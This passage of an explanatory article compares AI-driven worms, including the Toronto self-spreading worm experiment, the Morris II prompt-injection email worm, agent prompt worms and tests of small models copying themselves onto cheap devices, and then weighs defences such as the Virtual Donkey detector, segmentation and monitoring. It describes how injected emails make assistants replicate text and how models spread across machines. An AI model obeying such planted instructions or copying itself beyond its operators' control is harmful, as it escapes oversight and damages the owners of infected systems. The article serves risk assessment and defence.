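The number of emails also matters, because a copy that stays in a mailbox can spread through later emails. A user who wrote to 100 new people would infect one of them on average, even at the lower density (100 × 0.2 × 0.05). But few people write to that many new contacts in a short time, and the 20% would probably be lower in a large mailbox.

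An average over all email users can also be misleading, because susceptible assistants are likely to come in clusters. A company that buys an assistant may well give it to all its staff. Nearly everyone in that office would then be susceptible, even if only one person in twenty was susceptible elsewhere. The worm could spread through the office but rarely get out. It would also run out of new recipients sooner than the example suggests, since colleagues mostly write to the same few people.

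### A network where every machine was vulnerable

In the Toronto test, the density of vulnerable machines was 100%, because the researchers had planted a weakness on every machine. Every machine could reach every other, and none had active defences. Guan and colleagues call this density "artificial" and describe the open network layout as a worst case. A real company would have well-protected machines among the weak ones.

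If only one machine in twenty had a weakness the Toronto worm could use, a network of 33 would contain one or two such machines, and the first copy might find nothing to infect. A company with 1,000 machines would have about 50. A low density would slow the worm down but might not stop it, because it can keep searching. This is an advantage over Morris II, which can reach only the people its victims write to.

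The delay could be long, however. At the test runs' average of nine to ten attempts a day, trying each of the 950 secure machines once would take about 100 days. The worm might give up on many of them quickly, and it would work faster if it captured more GPUs than the two or so that each test run could use. But somebody might notice its hundreds of failed attacks.

The main objection to the experiment is therefore that the test conditions favoured the worm. Dan Lahav expects its clumsy behaviour to set off security defences, but the experiment had none.

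Guan and colleagues reply that they left out other obstacles because they wanted to study how well the worm reasons about each machine. In their view, the missing defences limit what the test shows about this prototype but do not affect the finding that such a worm is possible. They drew the weaknesses from established lists, including the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use, so each one was realistic, even though no ordinary company would have one on every machine.

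The reply is partly convincing, because a worm that can work out attacks on two dozen different machines is a real result at any density. But the 61.8% can't be used to predict what would happen at a company with defences and mostly secure machines. The paper's wording is careful about this in the limitations section but less careful elsewhere, where it refers to the worm spreading across "a realistic network".

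The Morris II experiments had the same weakness, because all 20 employees used the same susceptible assistant and the density was therefore also 100%. Zhang and colleagues dismiss such settings as "toy sandboxes", which is harsh but largely fair. Their own tests used real agent software but also took place in a small simulated setting.

### How fast each worm spreads

Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software, had infected about 359,000 machines by its peak day, 19 July 2001. It sent the same attack to one address after another without studying the target. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its 33 machines because its model had to study each target and plan an attack.

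| Worm | Hosts reached | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red (2001) | About 359,000 | Most of them within a day |
| WannaCry (2017) | More than 300,000 | Days |
| Morris II | Not measured outside a fixed chain | Not measured |
| Toronto worm | Half of 33 | About five days |
| Chain of copies in the test by Air and colleagues | 3 | 2 hours 41 minutes |

The last row looks fast for an AI-driven worm, but those agents had a named target and a fairly easy flaw each time.

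The Toronto worm's growth was roughly linear at first, then slowed as it ran out of easy machines. Worms like Code Red accelerate at first because every new copy also attacks. One likely reason the Toronto worm didn't is that each run had a fixed amount of computing power, so 20 copies had to share what the first copy had used alone.

The worm started an average of about three copies a day. At that constant rate, it would need more than 300 years to match Code Red's total. If it instead kept doubling at the average rate implied by the week's result, about once every 1.6 days, it would need about a month. The experiment can't show which is closer to how the worm would spread in a large network. That would depend mainly on how many suitable GPUs it captured.

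A real worm would probably be slower than the test worm in the first days, before it had captured many GPUs. Later, a real worm that was still capturing GPUs might be faster, because the test worm was limited to the laboratory's fixed supply of computing.

Morris II spreads at the pace of people's email. If each infected client infected 20 others within one to three days, as claimed in the third version of the Morris II paper, the total number of infections would pass Code Red's in the fifth round, after 5 to 15 days. But that round alone would require 3.2 million more people with susceptible assistants. If each client infects 20 others when everyone is susceptible, it would infect only one when one recipient in twenty is susceptible, and the outbreak would stop growing.

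Prompt worms among agents might be faster still, though Zha and Wang's estimate of minutes is not a measurement.

### Small models on household devices

The Toronto worm's model needed a kind of GPU that almost no home has. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which estimated that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves between devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes.

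The researchers bought 15 of these TV boxes for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, so they split it across all 15. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news account of the study, the model produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 tokens (perhaps 25,000 words) a day.

This part of the study showed that cheap devices can together run a fairly capable model. It did not show a worm spreading, because the researchers installed the model themselves. The boxes were also all on one local network. Few homes have 15 of them, so a real worm would have to link boxes in different homes over the internet, which would probably be slower still.

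In a second test, a model with nine billion parameters had to install and run another small model on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. The Chinese account lists a small Jetson Nano board among them, along with a Mac and an RTX 4090, an expensive gaming graphics card. The result shows that a small model can deal with unfamiliar machines, though some of these were far more powerful than a TV box.

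*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes a test of whether a worm could spread through a simulated network of eight cloud computers. The computers behaved like Android devices, but the test used no household devices. The researchers placed a worm on one computer and instructed it to find the others, copy itself and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth, as 华尔街见闻 reports. Both totals include the starting machine, so the worm could infect at most seven others. The smaller open-weight models could complete individual steps but not the whole sequence.

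The researchers had made breaking in easy. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". He objected that they had left the machines open to anyone, without a password or login. He pointed out that the test software started the AI programs and that the researchers had explicitly told the programs to spread.

His point about the open machines is the strongest, because the Toronto worm failed most often at breaking in. But it is a weaker objection for cheap TV boxes than for office servers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, notes that Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under an attacker's control), infected more than two million devices, mostly boxes of this kind. The objection that the researchers told the programs to spread matters only for the question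 of rogue AI, because a criminal who released a worm would give it the same instruction.

The test was also limited because GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. According to the Chinese account, it installed Llama 3.1 8B, which has only eight billion parameters, on each machine. GLM-5.2 is too large to fit on one of the TV boxes. The test therefore showed that a large model can spread a small one, and the forecast depends on small models becoming good enough to do the work GLM-5.2 did.

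Zhou and Freeman expect models with up to 30 billion parameters to match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026 if such models keep improving at their past rate. They add that small models able to spread in this way "may be possible soon after". Some coverage merged the two forecasts. According to the subheading of Stanciuc's article, for example, the researchers think self-spreading AI could arrive in 2026. Their forecast for 2026 covers only the simplified test, in which the machines were open. No small model appears to have publicly passed that test by early December.

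If such a worm appeared, it would spread slowly. Stanciuc reports that each copy would probably take a day or more, and Nolan reports that the number of infected devices would double every few days. If the number doubled every three days, a worm would need about nine weeks to grow from one device to Kimwolf's two million, assuming it kept finding open devices and nobody removed it.

Two million devices would also provide little computing power for their number. In groups of 15, they could run about 133,000 copies of the model at once, all very slowly. Their combined computing power would roughly equal that of 40 high-end Nvidia H100 chips, and the Toronto team had 30 GPUs in its laboratory. A worm of this kind could be very widespread and hard to switch off with little more computing power than one university research group.

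### Has either kind of worm appeared outside a laboratory?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an AI-driven worm or a prompt worm spreading outside a researcher's test. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, from August 2026, treats Morris II as evidence that such a worm is feasible, not as one observed on public email systems.

An AI worm on the scale of Code Red would be hard to miss, so the lack of reports is good evidence against a large outbreak but much weaker evidence against a small one. A prompt worm that infects 0.1 new users for each existing one would disappear after a few mailboxes, and its victims might mistake the strange text for a software error. An investigator who found an AI-driven worm on three servers might blame a human intruder, because both use the same known flaws and stolen passwords.

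Some of the ingredients have already appeared in real attacks, such as the spying operation that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 and the break-in at Hugging Face, but neither involved a worm. Attackers also still take over poorly secured devices in large numbers. Stanciuc reports that in 2026 a network linked to the Chinese state took control of 1,500 routers and other devices.

According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts commenting on the study by Air and colleagues worried more about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar hacking techniques than about AI spreading on its own. Automated hacking seems the more immediate danger because an AI-driven worm is difficult to build and slow to spread, and criminals who only want many weak devices can already get them with ordinary malware.

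## Defences: what stops each worm

Each time Morris II spreads, it passes through an email application and a language model, and a company such as Google or Microsoft often runs both. That company can filter what goes into the model or comes out of it, or train the model to ignore instructions in other people's emails. One such change protects all of the company's customers at once. Agents that people run themselves, such as OpenClaw, are harder to protect. Their developers can publish a safer version, but each owner has to install it, as was the case with the patch against WannaCry.

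No AI company can do this for the Toronto worm, which runs a downloaded model on captured machines. Guan and colleagues therefore call such controls "structurally irrelevant" to stopping it, even if they worked perfectly.

AI companies can still control who uses their most capable models, but this only delays the spread of their abilities. In AISI tests reported by The Decoder, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 hacking tasks. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025. Withdrawing open-weight models would also hurt legitimate users, many of whom value them because no company can change them or shut them down.

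### The Virtual Donkey

Cohen and colleagues built a detector for Morris II called the Virtual Donkey. Because the worm has to repeat its own text to spread, the detector looks for drafts that share a long passage with one of the emails the model has just processed, which ordinary replies rarely do.

Once the model has written a draft, the detector compares it with each of those emails, using three standard measures of text overlap. A small statistical program then checks the highest score on each measure, and if the draft looks infected, the user gets a warning and chooses whether to send the email. The detector doesn't need a second language model, so it adds little cost or delay.

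To train and test the detector, the researchers had a model answer 50 emails for each of 100 Enron employees, once with the worm in the context and once without. They trained it on 70% of the 10,000 replies and tested it on the rest. It caught every infected reply and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of the ordinary ones.

The low false-alarm rate is better evidence that the method works than the 100% detection rate, because the researchers adjusted the detector's threshold until it missed nothing. Any detector can achieve that if it raises enough false alarms. The weakest of the three measures also caught everything by itself, but with false alarms on 13.1% of ordinary replies. At its default threshold, the detector still caught every infected reply, with 2.8% false alarms.

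Someone whose assistant drafts 30 emails a day would see a false alarm roughly every other day. If one draft in 10,000 contained a worm, there would be about 150 false alarms for each real one. Users can check a warning in seconds because the worm's instructions look nothing like a business email, but someone who has dismissed a hundred false alarms may dismiss a real one too.

The researchers also tested the detector on material unlike its training data. Its score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen infected reply as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score ranges depend on which measures of overlap the detector used.

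| Test material | Score |
|---|---|
| Enron emails with the original worm | 0.99–1.00 |
| The worm with a different harmful task | 0.99–1.00 |
| The worm with 20 other jailbreaks | 0.96–1.00 |
| Emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State | 0.79–0.97 |

The detector's results varied little between worms but a lot between mailboxes. A score of 0.79 means that the detector ranked about one pair in five in the wrong order. Cohen and colleagues describe the Clinton results as high, which overstates the lower end of that range. A company would need to test the detector on its own mail before relying on the 1.5%.

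They also did not test it against attackers who adapt to it, so they present it as a way to make an attack harder rather than prevent one. The defence would still be worth having, since they knew of nothing at the time that would stop someone from releasing such a worm.

The detector only stops a copy of the message from leaving the mailbox. The original stays in the store until someone deletes it. A message that leaks data without copying itself needs a different defence.

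### Limiting what an assistant stores and does

An assistant can also avoid storing the worm. Cohen and colleagues suggest saving only emails from an approved list of senders, or only those that the user has sent or answered. An attacker's unsolicited email would then stay out of the store unless the user replied to it. But the assistant would also lose information such as a new customer's first enquiry. This defence works best against the attacker's first email, because later copies come from colleagues whom the user trusts.

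The Morris II paper considers three other filters and finds drawbacks in each. A second language model could read every email and draft, but it would add cost and delay. A program that recognises known jailbreaks is poor at catching unfamiliar ones. A length limit would block many harmless long emails.

Human review suits an assistant that writes a few drafts a day, but not an agent that acts all the time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States have issued guidance on AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports their warning that agents may have far too much access to data and tools and can act faster than people can review. Limiting an agent's access reduces the amount of supervision it needs.

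The 2026 research on prompt worms supports this approach. Zha and Wang's attack works only if an agent saves untrusted text, rereads it and acts on it, so preventing any one of these steps stops the attack. The agent's software could keep strangers' messages out of the notes it reads at start-up, or label all saved text with its source. It could also require the owner's approval for any command that traces back to an outsider. AgentWorm succeeded most often through add-ons, so those need at least as much scrutiny as chat messages.

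The seven stages that Brodt and colleagues describe lead to a similar conclusion. Nobody can reliably keep hostile text away from an assistant whose job is to read strangers' emails, but a defender can still block a later stage. An agent that can't send messages or change shared files can't pass a worm on, even if the hostile text controls it completely.

### "You can't patch your way out of it"

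Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity at the Open Institute of Technology who was not one of the researchers, told Live Science that the Toronto worm doesn't depend on one type of vulnerability, so if someone patches one hole, "it finds another." Live Science used this line as the headline of its article on the worm.

He is right that no single patch would end an outbreak. Defenders could not learn every flaw to repair from a captured copy of the Toronto worm, as they could from a copy of the 1988 worm. Guan and colleagues say, more carefully, that a patch may close one route but does not protect against everything the worm could try.

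Patching still helps. The prototype does not discover unknown flaws in widely used software, so on each machine it needs a known flaw, a careless setting or a stolen password. A machine has a limited number of these, and an owner who fixes them all leaves this worm with no way in. Each repaired machine also reduces the share of machines that are vulnerable, which slows the worm's spread elsewhere.

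The bigger problem is that many of these weaknesses have no patch, so the owner has to change a setting or password or correct the company's own code. The worm can take over even a fully repaired machine if that machine's administrator password is stored in a file on another one.

Guan and colleagues' main worry about patching is that a worm could use a newly published flaw within hours, before most organisations have installed the patch. The worry is reasonable because the worm in their experiment used flaws published after its model's training, although the experiment did not measure how soon after publication a worm could use a flaw.

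They advise defenders to compare how long it takes to test and install a patch with how long a worm takes to spread. The Toronto worm reached half of its test network in about five days, so if a company takes two weeks to install a patch, a similar worm could do most of its damage before then. The company would need another way to slow the worm in the meantime.

### Defences that don't depend on the exploit

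Segmentation means dividing a network into parts that can't freely connect to one another. Suppose a company splits 33 machines into three groups of 11 and blocks all traffic between the groups. A worm that starts in one group can infect at most 11 machines, however many weaknesses it finds. Most companies need some connections between groups, such as access to a shared file server, but they can watch those few connections closely. The Toronto test network had no such divisions.

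Zero trust means checking identity and permission for every access request, even one from inside the network. A copy of the worm on an office printer could not log in to the payroll server just because both machines are in the same building. Multifactor authentication makes a stolen password less useful by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

These measures limit the damage before anyone notices the worm. After that, the company has to disconnect the infected machines, remove every copy and change any password the worm may have collected. The Toronto researchers missed one copy in a clean-up, and it still had working passwords and spread again.

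Cutting off the worm's computing power may also contain it, though nobody appears to have tested this. A copy on a printer or camera depends on a model running elsewhere. Guan and colleagues say that removing any single machine would not stop the worm, because captured GPUs can be spread across the network. But only five of the 33 test machines counted as GPU machines, and a company with so few could protect them first and disconnect them quickly in an outbreak. It would also have to block unknown outgoing connections, so that the remaining copies could not use a GPU captured elsewhere.

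Monitoring can detect a worm by its behaviour, even when nobody knows which flaw it used. The Toronto worm made unusual network connections, added its own login keys to machines and tried the same passwords on one machine after another. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, told Live Science that "even a basic monitoring setup" could flag some of its activity, such as its repeated attempts to break in.

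Agee's view is plausible, especially since most of the worm's attempts failed and it took days to spread. But the test network had no monitoring, so nobody knows how soon a security team would have noticed the worm. Guan and colleagues also deliberately left out features for hiding it, so future worms may be less conspicuous. The team plans to release its test environment, which would let other researchers measure how well particular defences work.

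### Is basic security still enough?

Agee called the experiment a proof of concept in "a target-rich test environment" and doubted that the worm would work reliably against a company with even minimal defences. Bob Hutchins recommended the usual measures of patching software promptly and using strong passwords and multifactor authentication. He called the claim that the worm could target almost any device "technically correct and emotionally misleading", because any device with vulnerable software has always been at risk.

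The NCSC largely agreed in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November. Since September, it had seen a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents, often with software originally made for organisations to test their own security. Johnson reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) that the agency considered almost all of these attacks preventable through good security practice and approaches such as zero trust.

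According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attacks exploited no new weaknesses. The NCSC also described them as noisy, or easy to detect, but warned that this might change. Attackers had already become faster at finding mistakes, and could now find in minutes a forgotten login key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

People directed the agents in the attacks the NCSC described, so those attacks were not worms. But they exploited the same sort of known weaknesses as the Toronto worm, so the advice should apply to the worm too.

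A test published a week later suggests that basic security may not always be enough. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier simulated networks. The models found their own way in, since AISI had not planted one. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026), at a median cost of $168 per success (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026).

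In the test, nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The NCSC cautioned against concluding that AI can now reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It thought defenders could probably detect such attacks, though detection helps only if they respond in time.

The result is also weak evidence of what a worm could do today. OpenAI has not released the weights of these models, so a worm could not run them on captured machines, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict their use for hacking. Provider controls do matter for models like these. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027. A model small enough for the GPUs in an ordinary office would probably take longer to get there.

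The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told organisations to reassess their risk. As KBY Technologies summarises it, the advice covers several measures:

- Disconnect systems from the internet if they don't need to be on it.
- Patch the remaining internet-facing systems within hours, not days, and monitor them continuously.
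- Replace or disconnect old systems that nobody can patch or monitor.
- Use passkeys, which replace passwords, or multifactor authentication where passkeys aren't available.
- Keep tested backups and practise responding to an attack.

Most of this is familiar, but patching within hours is hard. Companies usually test a patch first because it can break something else, and Johnson mentions outages in the United States that seem to result partly from the rush to patch flaws found by AI. A company that can't safely patch that fast has more reason to segment its network.

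### Using the same models for defence

David Lie told Scientific American that AI can help repair the weaknesses an AI-driven worm would attack, calling the two uses "mirrors of each other". Guan and colleagues propose adapting their prototype to find and patch weaknesses in an organisation's own network.

Early results are encouraging. AISI used advanced models to find errors in the set-up of its own cloud systems, though the methods that involved more human work gave more useful results. The British government began Project DROMOS, in which AI searches government networks for weaknesses, as a four-week pilot. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government then expanded the project, which found hundreds of possible problems, some critical.

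After finding weaknesses, defenders still have to fix them. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, urged organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers years of hidden flaws in a short time. Guan and colleagues want more automation for patching too, including tools that check whether a patch works.

Britain is also planning AI agents that respond to attacks. Futurescot describes the NCSC's vision of "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain break-ins as they happen. The government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of such agents, which will focus on detecting and blocking attacks.

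Defenders have to be more careful with their agents than attackers do. *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), another NCSC post, says in its summary that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if an agent crashes a server, but a hospital may have to cancel operations if its own agent wrongly disconnects one.

The NCSC argues in its annual review that defenders will keep a structural advantage because they control their systems and can change them. But David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. Both could be right, since defenders benefit from their advantage only if they use it, which the NCSC says will take investment.

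Makers of insecure products could also do more. The owner of a cheap camera may never change its factory password, but the manufacturer could ship every camera with a different one. Martin reports that the British government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that their insecure products cause. No AI company can switch off a worm like Toronto's once it arrives, but liability would put some responsibility on companies that can act beforehand.
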